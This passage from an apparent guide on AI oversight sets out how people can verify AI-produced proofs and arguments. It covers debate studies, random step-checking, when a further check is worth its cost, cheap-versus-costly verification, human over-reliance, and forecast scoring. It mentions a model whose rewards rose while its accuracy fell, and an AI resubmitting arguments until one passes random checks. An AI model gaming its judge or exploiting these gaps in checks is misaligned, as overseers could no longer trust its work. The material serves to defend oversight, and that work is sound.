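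In the baseline, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent in the baseline, and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers. The gain in accuracy is small, and the steadier judge matters more to an overseer, who usually has no answer key for checking whether training has gone wrong. The result also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem.

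All the judges in that experiment were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 human judges across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each made three contributions of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions. About half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

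| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvements for people who read debates are unlikely to be due to chance, but these people were still far from reliable judges. The single adviser, who resembles an AI system that selects its own evidence, didn't help at all. The effect varied among AI judges, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

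The debaters had no training in debate, so the experiment doesn't show what people would conclude after hearing debaters trained to win. Of these studies, only the one by Kirchner and colleagues both trained for checkable answers and used human judges, and it used simple problems and a very short time limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

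### Rules for the overseer

Before the overseer chooses which steps to check, the AI should submit a final version of its argument, including its definitions and the results it cites, and the overseer should keep a copy. If the AI later changes a step, earlier checks of anything that depends on that step no longer count. Barnes and Christiano also suggest having a saved copy of the AI answer questions about what a step means. This copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't adjust the step's meaning to suit the dispute.

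The record should also include rejected attempts. Suppose a claim is false and each argument for it has 40 steps, one of which is wrong. A check of ten randomly chosen steps will miss the wrong one 75 percent of the time. If the AI may submit three such arguments, with a new random selection of steps checked each time, at least one will be accepted 98 percent of the time.

The AI's answers can guide the overseer's next question, as long as some checks don't depend on those answers. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the risk of accepting a false claim, and the limit holds however the AI responds. The proof requires that a false claim have a known chance of failing the check in every round. Questions that only clarify the argument don't count as checks.

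More rounds also make it more likely that a true claim will fail a test by mistake. Suppose a false claim passes each random test at most half the time, and the reader misjudges 1 percent of tests. Over five rounds, a false claim has at most a 3.3 percent chance of passing every test, and a true claim has about a 5 percent chance of failing at least one.

The scope record should show what nobody checked and who chose each part that someone checked. Steps the AI offered for checking should add nothing to d unless the overseer has tested how the AI chooses. One test is to give the AI past arguments with known errors, ask for the ten weakest steps in each, and count how often the list includes the error. If it usually does, the overseer can check the AI's list first and then some random steps.

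Finally, lack of access is evidence against an argument when it is more common for unsound arguments than for sound ones. Suppose the AI can supply a requested derivation for 90 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of unsound ones. If it fails to supply one, confidence in the argument falls from 0.7 to 0.37. If the developer withholds the same material for every argument, for example to protect trade secrets, the refusal doesn't change confidence. But the withheld part still limits d, as the unchecked Kepler computations did. If that part accounts for 30 percent of the risk, even a perfect check of everything else can raise confidence from 0.7 to only 0.89.

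## Deciding whether to rely on the claim

A probability of 0.89 may be enough for one use of a claim and far too low for another, depending on what a mistake would cost. Let G be the gain from relying on a true claim and L the loss from relying on a false one, both compared with not relying on it. If the claim is true with probability p, relying on it brings an average of pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

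**p > L / (L + G)**

If the overseer would lose nine times as much by relying on a false claim as they would gain by relying on a true one, they should rely on the claim only if p, the probability that it is true, is above 0.9. A researcher deciding whether to spend a day building on a lemma might lose about as much as they could gain, so their threshold is 0.5. Someone who could lose a thousand times what they could gain has a threshold of 0.999. If the overseer plans to use the argument as well as its conclusion, p should be the probability that the argument is sound.

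A higher threshold also requires a check that is better at catching errors. If the claim starts with a probability of 0.7, a clean check raises it to 0.9 only if d, the chance that the check would catch an error, is at least 0.74. Reaching 0.999 requires a d of nearly 0.998. GPT-5.5 found 66 percent of the errors in AI-written research proofs, so one clean reading by that model would not be enough to reach either threshold.

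When the overseer has only a range for p, both ends may still lead to the same decision. The combinatorics argument by GPT-6 Astra had a probability between 0.54 and 0.90 after a good check. An overseer with a threshold of 0.5 can rely on it, and one with a threshold of 0.95 should not. An overseer with a threshold of 0.75 would benefit from finding out more about how hard the problem is. The overseer can also reduce the loss from mistakes. If a backup system cuts that loss from nine times the gain to three times, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

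### When another check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing only if its result could change what the overseer does. Suppose relying on a claim gains $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $90,000 if it is false. Relying on it then makes money on average only if the probability that it is true is above 0.9. If the overseer currently puts that probability at 0.85, relying on the claim would lose $5,000 on average, so without another check the overseer would not rely on it and would gain nothing.

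A specialist offers a check that would expose a false claim 80 percent of the time and never rejects a true one. If the overseer relies on the claim only after a clean result, there are three outcomes:

- The claim is true and passes, with probability 0.85, and the overseer gains $10,000.
- The claim is false but passes, with probability 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the overseer loses $90,000.
- The claim is false and the check exposes it, with probability 0.12, and the overseer neither gains nor loses.

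The average is $8,500 − $2,700, or $5,800, so the check is worth buying at any price below that. If the check also rejected 20 percent of true claims and the overseer dropped those claims, its value would fall to $4,100.

The same check has a different value at other probabilities.

| Probability before the check | Average result without it | Average result with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
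| 0.30 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.85 | $0 | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| 0.90 | $0 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| 0.95 | $5,000 | $8,600 | $3,600 |
| 0.99 | $9,000 | $9,720 | $720 |

A further check is most valuable when the probability that the claim is true is at the threshold for relying on it, where the overseer is most unsure what to do. If the probability is 0.30, even a clean result would leave it too low to rely on the claim.

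A weaker check with a d of 0.3 would raise the probability from 0.85 to only 0.89. The overseer still wouldn't rely on the claim, so this check is worth nothing on its own. But two such checks that miss errors independently together have a d of 0.51 and are worth about $1,900. An overseer who judges each check separately might reject checks that are worth making together.

### Cheap checks and costly ones

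An overseer with thousands of claims can't work out the value of a check for each one by hand. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a rule for such cases. A check that takes few resources, such as an AI model's rating, gives every response a score between 0 and 1. The rule then accepts the response, rejects it, or sends it to a check that takes more resources, such as inspection by a person.

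Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that a response with a score of w is right with probability w. Measure all costs in units of one costly check, and let a be the cost of accepting a wrong response and b the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting then costs a(1 − w) on average, rejecting costs bw, and the costly check costs 1. The cheapest choice is to

- accept if w is above 1 − 1/a,
- reject if w is below 1/b,
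- pay for the costly check in between.

If a is 20 and b is 5, the rule is to accept above 0.95 and reject below 0.2. If mistakes do so little harm that the demanding check is never worth doing, the two thresholds merge into one at a/(a + b). This is the same as L/(L + G) when the loss from rejecting a right response is the missed gain, G.

Calibrated scores save money only if many of them are close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

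They judge the rule by three measures. The type-I error rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts without a costly check, and the type-II error rate is the share of right responses it rejects without one. The third measure is how often it uses the costly check. If the costly check never errs, the type-I rate equals 1 − d for the whole procedure, and the type-II rate equals the procedure's false alarm rate, f.

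Real scores may not be calibrated, so the Selective Strong Verification algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user sets a target for each error rate. Whenever the thorough check shows that a response was wrong, the algorithm raises the accept threshold if the quick check's score was above it, and otherwise lowers the threshold slightly. With a target of 5 percent, each upward move is 19 times as large as each downward one, so the moves balance when one in 20 wrong responses scores above the threshold. The reject threshold moves in a similar way when a response turns out to be right.

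The algorithm also sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the costly check. Without these random checks, it could accept wrong responses indefinitely without detecting them. If it checks one in ten high-scoring responses, each wrong one it finds counts as ten.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on math problems and on Sudoku puzzles, where the model proposed one digit at a time.

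| Method on Sudoku | Accuracy | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm with 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm with 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm with 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1 percent targets, the algorithm needed 46 percent fewer thorough checks and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The savings were smaller on the hardest math problems, where the quick scores were less decisive. On those problems, the algorithm reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8. An overseer judging research proofs should probably expect results closer to these than to the Sudoku result.

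Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay near their targets whatever responses arrive, but the guarantee is loose for a short record. If the algorithm randomly checks 10 percent of confident responses and uses a step size of 0.05, the guarantee at 95 percent confidence still allows the type-I rate to be 35 percentage points above its target after 1,000 wrong responses, and 3 points above after 100,000. In the experiments, the rates were much closer to their targets. On the math problems, where the targets were 5 percent, they ended between 4.3 and 5.3 percent.

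The guarantee also covers only the average over all responses. Suppose 900 wrong claims are in algebra and 100 are in geometry, and the procedure accepts 9 of the algebra claims and 41 of the geometry claims. Its type-I rate is 5 percent overall but 41 percent in geometry. The guarantee also doesn't determine the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which depends on the starting probability that a claim is right. If both error rates are 5 percent, an accepted claim is right with probability 0.98 when 70 percent of the claims were right to begin with, but only 0.68 when 10 percent were. Finally, the proof assumes that the human inspectors' verdicts are correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors they miss.

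### How people respond to partial verification

These calculations assume that people act on the probabilities, but partial verification may make people more or less confident than it should. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) observed 23 students, mostly undergraduates, writing linear algebra proofs in ordinary language. The system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and showed the student its interpretation in words, with a green mark if the proof had succeeded. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before submitting a proof and then talked through the feedback.

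When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who had been unsure of it didn't become confident at once. One who had given a proof a 2 said, "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising." Students became more confident as they went through the proof and confirmed that the system had interpreted each step as they intended. This was sensible, because a green mark applies only to the system's interpretation of a step. But the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from verification and how much from rereading the proof.

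Experts judged that the system had misinterpreted 2 percent of the correct steps but 19 percent of the incorrect ones (22 of 117), where misinterpretation did the most harm. This often happened because the system silently fixed a small mistake while translating. Even if all 22 of those steps got a green mark, the system still caught about 80 percent of the incorrect steps. Students could catch many of the rest, since they agreed with the experts on 83 percent of misinterpreted steps. But they looked at the steps with error messages first, and in three cases they overlooked a misinterpretation, usually because the step was green.

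A step marked green can also be true for a different reason than the reader thinks. One student learned from comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, which was not why the student had believed it. Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know the code existed, although reading it told them nothing more that they needed. An overseer should be wary of that reassurance, because it would be just as strong if the code proved the wrong statement.

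The students also wrongly doubted about 9 percent of the system's accurate feedback, but they believed only about 1 percent of its inaccurate feedback. Part of this caution may have come from the researchers asking them each time whether the feedback was right. One student searched the web and rejected a correct error message after reading only the opening words of an AI-generated summary, "Yes, you can", although the rest of the summary supported the message.

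The form of the supporting evidence matters too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to find errors in AI-generated answers with one of three aids: the full source document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages from it, or an AI model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with the passages judged the answers about as well as people with the full document, and faster. People with the AI explanations were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. There was evidence that longer answers could make this worse. These results give an overseer a reason to show a reviewer the exact wording of a cited theorem instead of an AI system's account of why the theorem applies.

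*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states its main result in its title. The study's longer version of the reasoning was Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw output, rewritten under instructions to give three reasons supporting the final decision as if the writer were still working it out. Text like this can raise trust without giving the reader any way to find a mistake.

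To measure reliance, researchers need to know which answers are right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a chatbot gave each of 199 participants correct answers half the time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that partly correct answers complicate such measurements. One solution is to plant the errors, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) did by putting plausible misinformation into a model's answers and measuring how much of it influenced people's finished work.

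### Is a Lean check an appeal to authority?

Some people would refuse to rely on a claim at any of these probabilities until they understood it. Benjamin Friedman's essay in Proofs and Prompts bases this view on Descartes' method of accepting nothing until entirely convinced of it, and calls belief in a Lean check basically an appeal to authority. Friedman grants that this standard is too strict for most of life, but he thinks mathematicians can meet it because they study abstract objects. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. He thinks Lean automates the skeptic's part, but that its certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts.

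The usual reply is that mathematicians already depend heavily on what other people tell them. Pelc notes that they often have no access to a proof but must still form a belief about the result. Geist and colleagues report that some mathematicians insist on understanding every proof their work depends on, while many others use published results without doing so. They quote Thomas Hales, who would have felt fortunate to work through the 1,728-page proof of one fundamental theorem in a year. He asked whether the reputations of the author and the editors were enough for him to cite the theorem.

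This reply shows that Friedman's standard is stricter than common practice, but not that common practice is safe. Some philosophers think a listener may accept testimony unless there is a reason for doubt, while others, following Hume, want positive evidence that the source is reliable. An overseer should side with Hume, because without a known error rate for the source, there is no value for d. *The role of testimony in mathematics* suggests that many mathematicians do much the same, since they want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it.

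A Lean check does well by Hume's standard because anyone with enough computing power can repeat it. Fukui describes how Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof himself, listed the axioms, and ran a separately written kernel on the result. An overseer usually can't test a referee's report this way. But an overseer who can't judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning still has to trust people who can, so Friedman is right that relying on a Lean check involves authority. The decision to rely on the check then depends on how often those people have been wrong.

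### Keeping score

Overseers are authorities too, and they can measure their own error rates by writing down each forecast in advance, along with what the checks covered. Once a claim is settled, the overseer notes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The average of these squared differences is the Brier score. Here is an invented record of ten claims, each with a forecast probability that it is true.

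| Claim | What someone had checked | Forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every step, by one specialist | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| 2 | Every step, by one specialist | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| 3 | Lean proof, but not whether its statement matched the paper | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| 4 | Lean proof, but not whether its statement matched the paper | 0.9 | False | 0.81 |
| 5 | Central lemma | 0.7 | True | 0.09 |
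| 6 | Central lemma | 0.7 | True | 0.09 |
| 7 | Ten random steps | 0.7 | False | 0.49 |
| 8 | Small cases | 0.4 | True | 0.36 |
| 9 | Small cases | 0.4 | False | 0.16 |
| 10 | Nothing | 0.4 | False | 0.16 |

The squared differences add up to 2.19, so the Brier score is 0.219. Six of the ten claims were true, so forecasting 0.6 every time would have scored 0.24, slightly worse than the overseer. Claim 4 alone accounts for more than a third of the total, because the Brier score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that are wrong.

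Grouping the claims by forecast gives a calibration table.

| Forecast | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

All three shares are below the forecasts, but ten claims are far too few to show overconfidence. If each of the first four claims had a 0.9 chance of being true, at least one would still fail 34 percent of the time. The notes on what was checked are more useful at this stage. In claim 4, the theorem proved in Lean was not the one in the paper, so the overseer can start comparing Lean statements with the paper's without waiting for a longer record.

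The Brier score also doesn't account for the stakes. If relying on a false claim does nine times as much harm as relying on a true one does good, an overseer who relied on the first four claims, three of which were true, gained three units and lost nine.

Settling only the easy claims would distort this record too. Suppose nobody ever settles claims 7 to 10. Five of the first six were true, and the Brier score for those six is 0.17, which looks better than the score for all ten. The overseer can calculate the best and worst scores that the missing results could produce. If the four unsettled claims all turned out the way the overseer thought more likely, the full score would be 0.16. If they all went the other way, it would be 0.26. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the six settled claims can't show that the overseer's forecasts are any better than that.

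The remedy is again to settle a random sample of claims, including ones that already seem certain. The sample has to be chosen before anyone knows which claims will be easy to settle. A claim that would take too much work to settle should be recorded as unsettled, not replaced with an easier one.
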